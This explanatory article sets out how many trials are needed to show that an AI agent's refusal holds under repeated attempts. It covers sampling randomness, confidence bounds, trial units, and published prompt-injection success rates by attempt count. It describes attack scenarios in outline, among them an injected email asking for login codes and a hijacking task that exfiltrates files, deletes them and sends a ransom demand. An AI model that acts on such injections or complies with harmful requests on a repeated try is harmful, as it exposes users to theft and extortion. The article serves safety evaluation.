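# How many trials it takes to show that an AI agent's refusal holds under repeated attempts

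## Why a refusal is a matter of probability

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. But a language model generates text by a partly random process, so a model that refuses a request may comply when someone sends the same words again. Many tests of refusal send each request only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) argues that a single answer is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary. The same problem applies to AI agents, which are language models that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent that fails to refuse can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text.

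An *attempt* is one try by a user or attacker to get the model to do something it should refuse. A *trial* is one try that a tester makes and scores as a refusal or a failure. A *failure* is an attempt or trial in which the model gives the harmful help or takes the harmful action, as judged by a person or program called the *grader*. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a single attempt ends in a failure, for a stated prompt or set of prompts. A failure rate of 0.1% means an average of one failure per thousand attempts.

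### Sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

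In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps, each a single token.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

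For the same scores, a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely step and a high one spreads it out. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 makes the least likely step roughly a hundred times more likely, but its probability is never exactly zero at either setting. Many systems exclude the least probable tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the 40 most probable, and an excluded token cannot appear. A harmful answer is still possible if its opening tokens are among those kept.

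The first few tokens of an answer strongly affect whether the model goes on to refuse, and they are usually enough to tell whether it is refusing (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*). Suppose 99.9% of the probability at the start of an answer lies on tokens that begin a refusal, and the rest on a word like "Here". About one answer in a thousand will then start with that other word, and it may well go on to comply, because every later token depends on the text before it. The failure rate for a prompt is the total probability of the answers the grader would count as failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) prints two answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to the same request about forging identity documents. One refuses flatly, while the other opens with a warning about the law and then starts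 on the steps.

A higher temperature reliably makes a model's answers vary more, but it does not necessarily make them more harmful. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven open models refused under the most predictable setting and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2, which is high. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts drew at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. However, about half of the 2,650 prompts in the full set should have been answered anyway, so some of the lost refusals were not failures. Larsen tested temperatures in the ordinary range on 876 harmful prompts, with five answers per prompt at each temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance) rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across Larsen's four models, however,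 full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent.

Large commercial models also vary in whether they refuse the same prompt. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used the providers' default settings and drew four new answers to each prompt that a model had refused once, excluding clearly harmful prompts. All six models screened, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, refused some prompts in one fresh conversation but not in another. The number of such prompts ranged from 9 to 144 per model. These results cover borderline requests, where one would expect refusals to vary most, and don't provide a failure rate for dangerous ones.

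A single token can have larger consequences in an agent, because the agent's program reads the model's text as a command. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a difference of one token between two runs can change which tool the agent calls. The tool then returns a different result, which changes the model's next input, and the runs diverge further.

### What greedy decoding changes

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. It is the limit of the softmax formula as T approaches zero, and setting the temperature to 0 usually selects it. If the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, the same prompt would always give the same answer, and the failure rate for that prompt would be either 0 or 1.

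Real servers can return different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, where each token is the one the model rates most probable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server that processes many users' requests together adds in an order that depends on how many requests it is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, 1,000 greedy answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the engineers switched to software that adds in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

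*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, across several kinds of hardware, the effect on a token's probability was negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A firm refusal, whose opening token has a probability close to 1, should therefore be fairly safe from rounding, and a borderline refusal less so. Small differences can grow more when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in such models. In Larsen's test, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, partly because the grader did not always give the same label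 to the same text.

Greedy decoding removes most of the variation in answers to an identical prompt, but users word the same request differently, and each wording has its own most probable answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, with no intention to deceive. They estimated the failure rate of every version by importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model and corrects for the alteration. Rewording often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate rose from 0.02% on the original wording to 45% on the worst rewrite. These rates are for sampled answers, and the greedy answer would still be a refusal after many of the shifts. But when a prompt fails 45% of the time, the greedy answer is close to the point where it could fail too.

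Some providers no longer let the caller set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. Anyone testing such a model has to work with sampled answers, as its users do.

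### From one attempt to many

If one attempt fails with probability p, the model refuses it with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, which means that the outcome of one does not alter the probabilities for another. The probability that the model refuses all N attempts is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

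P(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Failure rate p | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

If a refusal has probability p of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is close to Np while Np is well below 1. For example, a hundred attempts at 0.01% each give about a 1% chance. This approximation breaks down as Np approaches 1. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average, but about 37% of days will have none because some others have two or more.

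Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations that cover thousands of examples with deployed models that may process billions of queries a day. If an agent fails to refuse in 0.01% of attempts, a test of a thousand trials has less than a 10% chance of showing even one failure, but a billion attempts would produce about 100,000.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same from one to the next, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) state in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Sending an unchanged prompt in a new conversation each time comes close to meeting both conditions. Continuing in the same conversation does not, because the earlier refusal becomes part of the model's input. Jordan measured this effect using 60 harmless but touchy questions that asked for an opinion on which institution of some kind deserved a given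 criticism. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the question opened a conversation, and 65.8% of the time just after it had refused a more extreme version of the same question. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A tester who kept asking in one conversation would have overestimated how often Opus 5 answers in a new conversation and underestimated how often Gemini does.

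The second condition does not hold when an attacker rewords the request between attempts, or when the provider replaces the model but keeps its name. If the attempts are still independent but have different failure rates p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). A single wording with a high failure rate can then account for most of that chance.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

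Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test of how repetition affects a refusal. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, in plain wording and without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's training). Each of five open models answered every request once with greedy decoding, then 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. An automated grader scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

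| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on either measure, the count rose from 1 request to 56. The right-hand column probably still undercounts the requests that can produce a failure, because by the formula, a request with a failure rate of 0.01% has a 37% chance of producing no failure in 10,000 samples.

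With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave them to more. Such a reversal can happen whenever failure rates differ between prompts. A model that often fails on a few prompts looks worse in a short test than one that fails occasionally on most prompts, but with enough attempts the second model fails on more prompts. A ranking of models by refusal therefore needs to include the number of attempts per request.

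The left-hand column comes from greedy decoding and the right-hand one from sampling at temperature 1, so the gap between them reflects a change of setting as well as more tries, although the number of affected requests did climb steadily as samples accumulated. Grader error is a bigger concern. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 at random, then by the same formula 63% of safe requests would get at least one false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues got very different results from two graders when they sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. A grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted at least one success for each of the 50 requests, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions did so for half of them. Both graders had found no successes in the baseline run of the same requests, so repetition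 made a difference by either measure, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The percentages also do not apply to frontier systems. The five models are small, they answer without a reasoning stage, and the test covered single questions rather than conversations or tool use. A commercial provider may run separate classifiers that block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. Jordan's results suggest that the same mechanism is present in large commercial models, at least for borderline requests. Only trials of a given frontier system can show how often it fails on a given dangerous request.

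### Confidence levels and upper bounds

The failure rate has to be estimated from the number of failures in a set of trials. Ten failures in 10,000 trials suggest a rate of 0.1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.06% or 0.15% would also sometimes fail ten times. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one that Angell and colleagues apply to their own estimates, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18% for this result.

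In safety testing, the upper end of the interval is usually the one that matters. Testers can compute an *upper confidence bound* from the results, using a method that gives a limit at or above the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests. That share is the *confidence level*, commonly 95%. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which the probability of a count as low as the observed one falls to 5%. At a rate of 0.17%, 10,000 trials would produce ten or fewer failures only about 5% of the time, so 0.17% is the 95% upper bound. It is slightly lower than the top of the interval because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between its two ends.

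The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If many testers repeated the whole test and each computed a bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate, and the rest could not tell from their own data that their bound was too low. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below one particular bound, which would depend on an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Like the formula for N attempts, the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and share one failure rate.

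A short run of refusals is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Suppose a tester sends one harmful prompt 20 times, in 20 fresh conversations, and the model refuses every time. A model with a 14% failure rate would also refuse every time in about 5% of such tests, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 14%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

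## Stating the claim a test must support

Whether an upper bound of 14% is low enough depends on what the tester wants to claim. "The refusal holds" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the behaviour, the source of the prompts, the number of attempts N that the refusal must withstand, the tolerated risk ε and the confidence level. The tolerated risk is the highest acceptable probability of at least one failure in the N attempts. For an assistant that reads a user's email, the claim might be:

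*When incoming emails, drawn at random from a stated collection, ask the assistant to send a login code to an outsider, the probability that it sends at least one code in 100 attempts is at most 1% (95% confidence).*

The 1% is a risk in use, which remains even if the test result is correct, while the 95% describes only how reliable the test is.

The claim must specify which kind of refusal it covers, because a model can do well on one kind and badly on another. An agent may have to refuse its own user, or it may have to ignore a *prompt injection*, an instruction an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, covers both. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared, but it matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every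 prompt-injection test.

The source of the prompts matters just as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failure rate depends on the model, how the tester tries to get harmful output, the grader's rule and the sampling settings. If a model fails only on a type of prompt that is rare in the test but common in use, a series of trials with no failure puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

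Even a large number of failed attempts does not show that an assistant will withstand a more sophisticated attack. In a public challenge, 6,000 attempts to trick an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be 0.05%. The software developer Willison (2026) still advised against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

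### The target rate

The claim about N attempts implies a limit on the failure rate p of a single attempt. For independent attempts that share one failure rate, the claim requires

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ ε

Moving terms gives (1 − p)^N ≥ 1 − ε, and taking the N-th root of both sides gives 1 − p ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/N). The highest failure rate that satisfies the claim is therefore

p₀ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N)

The test must show that the model's failure rate is below this *target rate*, which is about ε/N for small ε. With N = 100 and ε = 1%, the exact value is 1 − 0.99^0.01 = 0.0001005, and the approximation gives 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 attempts. The approximation is never higher than the exact value, so a tester who uses it errs on the strict side.

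| Attempts N | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.105% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.00105% |

The test supports the claim if the upper confidence bound on p is below p₀. In the worked case, this takes tens of thousands of trials without a failure. Setting ε to zero would make p₀ zero too, and no finite number of trials can show that p is zero.

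N depends on how many attackers the claim covers. A hundred attempts may be a reasonable assumption for one attacker with limited access. If the claim is that none of 1,000 such attackers will succeed, N is 100,000 and the target failure rate falls to about one in ten million per attempt.

An average failure rate below p₀ can hide a bad prompt. Suppose 99 prompts out of 100 never fail and the last fails 1% of the time. The average is 0.01%, which meets the target in the worked case. An attacker who draws a new prompt at random for each attempt has about a 1% chance of success in 100 attempts, but one who knows the weak prompt and sends only that one has a 63% chance. A claim about *every* prompt in a collection therefore requires the worst prompt's failure rate to be below p₀, which is much harder to show.

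### Responses and prompts as units

A tester also has to decide what one trial is. It could be a single response, a prompt with several responses, an agent's episode (one run of a task from start to finish) or an attacker's campaign. N must count the same unit, or the formula for p₀ gives a target for the wrong rate.

Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's document on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts that it had kept out of training, and four drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which is between 0.24% and 1.2% of all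 responses.

Kaur argues that a claim about deployment should use the response rate, because users receive responses. The prompt rate is useful for a different claim because, on the same assumption about flagging, it estimates the chance that a prompt from this set produces a failure within five attempts.

More recent tests leave a similar gap. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, testers gave a coding agent 61 malicious requests ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, which means it failed to refuse in 59 of 610 trials. Those failures could have come from as few as 6 of the requests or as many as 59. An attacker who picked one of the requests at random and sent it ten times could therefore have had anywhere from about a 10% to a 97% chance of success. Reporting how many requests Mythos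 5.1 failed to refuse at least once would have shown the actual figure.

Kaur proposes a reporting template in which the developer would publish, for each type of harm, the unit, the number of trials, the number of failures in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt and how strongly responses to the same prompt agree. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly responses to the same prompt agreed.

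### Episodes with many decisions

An agent makes many decisions in the course of a task, and any of them could be the harmful one. Suppose an episode has k decision points and that, at each one, an agent that has done no harm so far takes a harmful action with probability q. The failure rate for the episode is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

which is about kq when kq is small. With 30 decision points and q = 0.01%, about 0.3% of episodes contain a harmful action. Over 100 episodes there are 3,000 decisions, and the chance of at least one harmful action is 26%. A rate of 0.01% would meet the 1% tolerance if each attempt involved one decision, but here it misses by a wide margin. To meet it with 30 decisions per episode, q would have to be about one in 300,000.

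In practice, q varies from step to step. It may be close to zero while the agent lists files and much higher just after it reads an attacker's text. Testing isolated decisions and extrapolating to whole episodes works only if the tests include the situations the agent would reach by itself, in the same proportions. Running whole episodes and counting each as one trial is usually safer. The formula for p₀ then applies to episodes, provided that each run starts from a clean state, with no memory or files carried over.

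The grader also needs a rule for episodes in which the agent begins the task and then stops, rather than refusing at the outset or completing the harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 experiment by the US government body CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. One task was to email the five largest files in the user's cloud storage to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent email, and then send the user a ransom demand. Under that rule, an agent that emailed the files but refused to delete them would count as having resisted, even though the outsider would already have the files.

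Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENT-RISK* why logs must record when harm happens. In their example, a monitor would stop a four-step episode at the third step. The stop would prevent harm at the fourth step but come too late for harm at the second. These two cases look the same in a log that records only whether the episode contained harm, no matter how many episodes are collected. In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm they could certify by as much as 2.5 times.

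Their example concerns an outside monitor, but the same ambiguity arises when the agent stops on its own. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by defining failure as the first harmful action, such as sending a file, and recording the step at which it happens. An agent that begins a malicious task but stops before any such action has not failed under this definition. A developer who wants the agent to refuse from the start would have to make that a separate claim with its own target rate.

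### Attackers who adapt

Skilled attackers read each reply, change their approach and try again. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes in this way has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. The fortieth probe depends on what the attacker learned from the previous thirty-nine, so it may be much more likely to succeed than the first, or the whole series may be following one bad idea. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carrying over nothing from the first.

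Counting the probes separately makes a test look much stronger than it is. Suppose five experts each send 100 probes and none succeeds. Treating the probes as 500 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate per probe, but treating each expert's probes as one campaign gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate per campaign. The same correction applies to public competitions. CAISI helped analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants could learn from their own earlier attempts, so the number of independent trials is far below 250,000.

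A claim about adaptive attackers should therefore use the campaign as its unit and limit how long each campaign can be. To keep the total risk to 1% over ten campaigns of up to 100 messages each, the target is a 0.1% risk per campaign. Very few testers could run enough expert campaigns to show a risk that low directly.

A few campaigns can be informative if the attackers succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented rates, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team does not break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.1/0.9 = 1/9). If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of trials and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to lower the odds as much. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but also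 85% of acceptable ones would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5 when it does not break a model.

To use this argument, testers need to know how often their campaign succeeds against a model that has the weakness, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory publishes such a figure. They also need the campaign's success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to measure. Even then, the argument only makes it less likely that a model belongs to a class defined as unsafe, and does not show that the model's failure rate is below p₀.

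### Published results by number of attempts

Developers and government testers have published some results for agents at two or more values of N, the number of attempts. Nearly all these results are for prompt injection. The measure is success within N attempts, which is the share of harmful requests or scenarios for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The CAISI experiment of January 2025 is an early example. The testers tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to the ransom scheme. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

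Later figures mostly come from Anthropic's system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported rates of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. With additional safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

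Gray Swan's newer benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm chose from public competitions because they worked against many models. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results at one, ten and 15 attempts. The last column of the table gives the rate predicted by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the one-attempt rate and N is the number of attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula, at the largest N |
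|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% at 25 | over 99.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.99% |
| Claude Fable 5, newer benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% at 10, 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% at 10, 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

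The rows are not a ranking of the models, because the test sets differ. The meaning of "attempt" also differs, because CAISI repeated the same attack, while Gray Swan estimates the chance that an attacker finds a working one within the given number of tries.

Every measured figure is below the prediction. For Fable 5.1 this is probably rounding, since the underlying rate is close to 0.07% and would give 1.0% at 15 attempts. For the older models, the likely reason is that failure rates differ between scenarios. If half the scenarios never failed and the other half failed 10% of the time, the average would be 5%, and the formula would predict a failure within 100 attempts in 99.4% of scenarios. The true figure would be 50%, because half the scenarios would never fail however many attempts were made. Extrapolating from an average single-attempt rate therefore tends to overstate the risk for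 a typical scenario and understate it for the weakest.

The choice of unit also changes how models compare. In another test on the same card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models.

| Model (reasoning on, no injection detectors) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
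| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Per attempt, Fable 5.1 failed about three and a half times as often as Opus 5. But an attacker with 200 attempts would have broken nearly the same number of scenarios with either model. A reader who saw only the 9.26% might miss that more than three quarters of the scenarios failed at least once.

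Some published success rates are per attempt, even though the test allowed many attempts. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher.

When VentureBeat compared four large developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts.

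The worked case set a target failure rate of 0.01%, which gives a 1% risk over 100 attempts. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which is seven times the target. In 23% of the runs a safety classifier passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it would in the product, so the result describes the combination of models. The result also combines several settings. At 15 attempts the attack success rate was 4.1% for agents using a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, so a claim about one of these settings would need its own trials.

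## How many trials a clean run must contain

The simplest way to show that a failure rate is below the target p₀ is a *clean run*, a series of trials with no failure. The tester fixes the number of trials n in advance and accepts the claim only if the model refuses in all of them. A model whose true failure rate is exactly p₀ passes with probability (1 − p₀)^n, and a worse model passes less often. This probability must be no higher than δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

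(1 − p₀)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p₀)

Reliability engineers call this the *success-run formula*. The tester rounds the answer up to a whole number.

| Target rate p₀ | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

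A target rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only about 54% more trials.

Nuclear engineers have used this kind of test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a power company that wanted to show that its reactor's shutdown software failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. The company planned to put the software through 5,000 simulated emergencies and accept no failures. By the formula, 4,603 without a failure would have been enough for 99% confidence.

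The calculation requires the trials to be independent and to share one failure rate. It also requires two conditions set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011): the grader reports a failure exactly when there is one, and each test case comes up as often in the test as it would in use.

### The rule of three

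After a clean run of any length, the tester can solve the same equation for the failure rate instead. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean run has probability δ:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound at 95% confidence is close to 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. A clean run of 300 trials gives a bound of about 1%, and one of 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

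The rule goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (*Journal of the American Medical Association*). Colombi, Beraha and colleagues credit the article with stressing that zero observed events do not show zero risk (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. The rule's figure is always slightly higher than the exact one, so it is the more cautious of the two.

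A clean run needs its own formula because the usual textbook interval does not work for it. That interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed failure rate p̂, and the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the interval has no width and seems to prove that the model never fails. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, warned doctors that such approximate methods do not work when no adverse events have been observed. It also matters whether a published bound is one-sided. The top of a two-sided 95% interval after a clean run is about 3.7/n, because the interval allows only 2.5% for error at that end.

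### Trials per attempt withstood

The target rate for a claim about N attempts with tolerated risk ε is p₀ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N), so ln(1 − p₀) = ln(1 − ε)/N. Putting this into the success-run formula gives

n = N · ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

The number of clean trials needed is therefore a fixed multiple of the number of attempts. At 95% confidence, the multiple is about 298 for a risk of at most 1%, about 58 for a risk of at most 5%, and roughly 3/ε for a small risk limit ε.

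| Attempts N | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 10 | 2,981 | 585 | 285 |
| 100 | 29,808 | 5,841 | 2,844 |
| 1,000 | 298,073 | 58,404 | 28,434 |
| 10,000 | 2,980,729 | 584,040 | 284,332 |

For the email assistant, which had to withstand 100 attempts with at most a 1% risk of failure, the test needs 29,808 clean trials. (The 29,956 in the earlier table is slightly higher because it uses the rounded target of 0.01%.) If an attempt is a whole episode, the tester has to run 29,808 episodes.

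A test to this standard needs about 298 trials for every attempt it covers. That may be practical for one attacker with 100 attempts, which takes about 29,800 trials, but a claim that none of 1,000 such attackers will succeed takes about 30 million.

### Tests that allow some failures

A zero-failure test often rejects models that meet the target comfortably. Suppose a model's failure rate is a tenth of the target, p₀. In a test of about 3/p₀ trials, it will fail 0.3 times on average, so its chance of failing at least once and being rejected is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a failure rate of about 1/58 of the target.

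The remedy is a longer test that tolerates a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the exact bound for any result. For k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials are failures. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, and the formula reduces to the one for a clean run.

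*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which uses the method to limit the errors of language models acting as judges, gives a short proof that the bound is valid. The computed bound is below the true rate only if the tester saw a count so low that, at the true rate, the probability of that count or a lower one was less than δ. Counts that low occur in at most a fraction δ of tests, so the bound is too low at most that often.

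When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer more simply. The bound is then a constant divided by n. At 95% confidence, the constant is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. The number of trials needed is the constant divided by p₀.

| Failures allowed | Poisson limit | Trials for p₀ = 0.01% | Pass rate at half the target | Pass rate at a tenth of the target |
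|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 | 77% | over 99.9% |

In all five tests, a model that fails at exactly the target rate passes 5% of the time. Allowing one failure takes 58% more trials than allowing none, and it cuts the chance of rejecting a model that fails at a tenth of the target rate from 26% to 8%. Even the test that allows ten failures rejects a model at half the target rate almost a quarter of the time. A developer who expects to meet the target only narrowly therefore needs a very long test.

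Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how lowering one risk raises the other when a test ends too soon. The test in the paper has to distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often. If the test ends at the first failure and the producer's risk is 5%, the bad system passes more than half the time. Waiting for the third failure reduces the bad system's chance of passing to about 2%.

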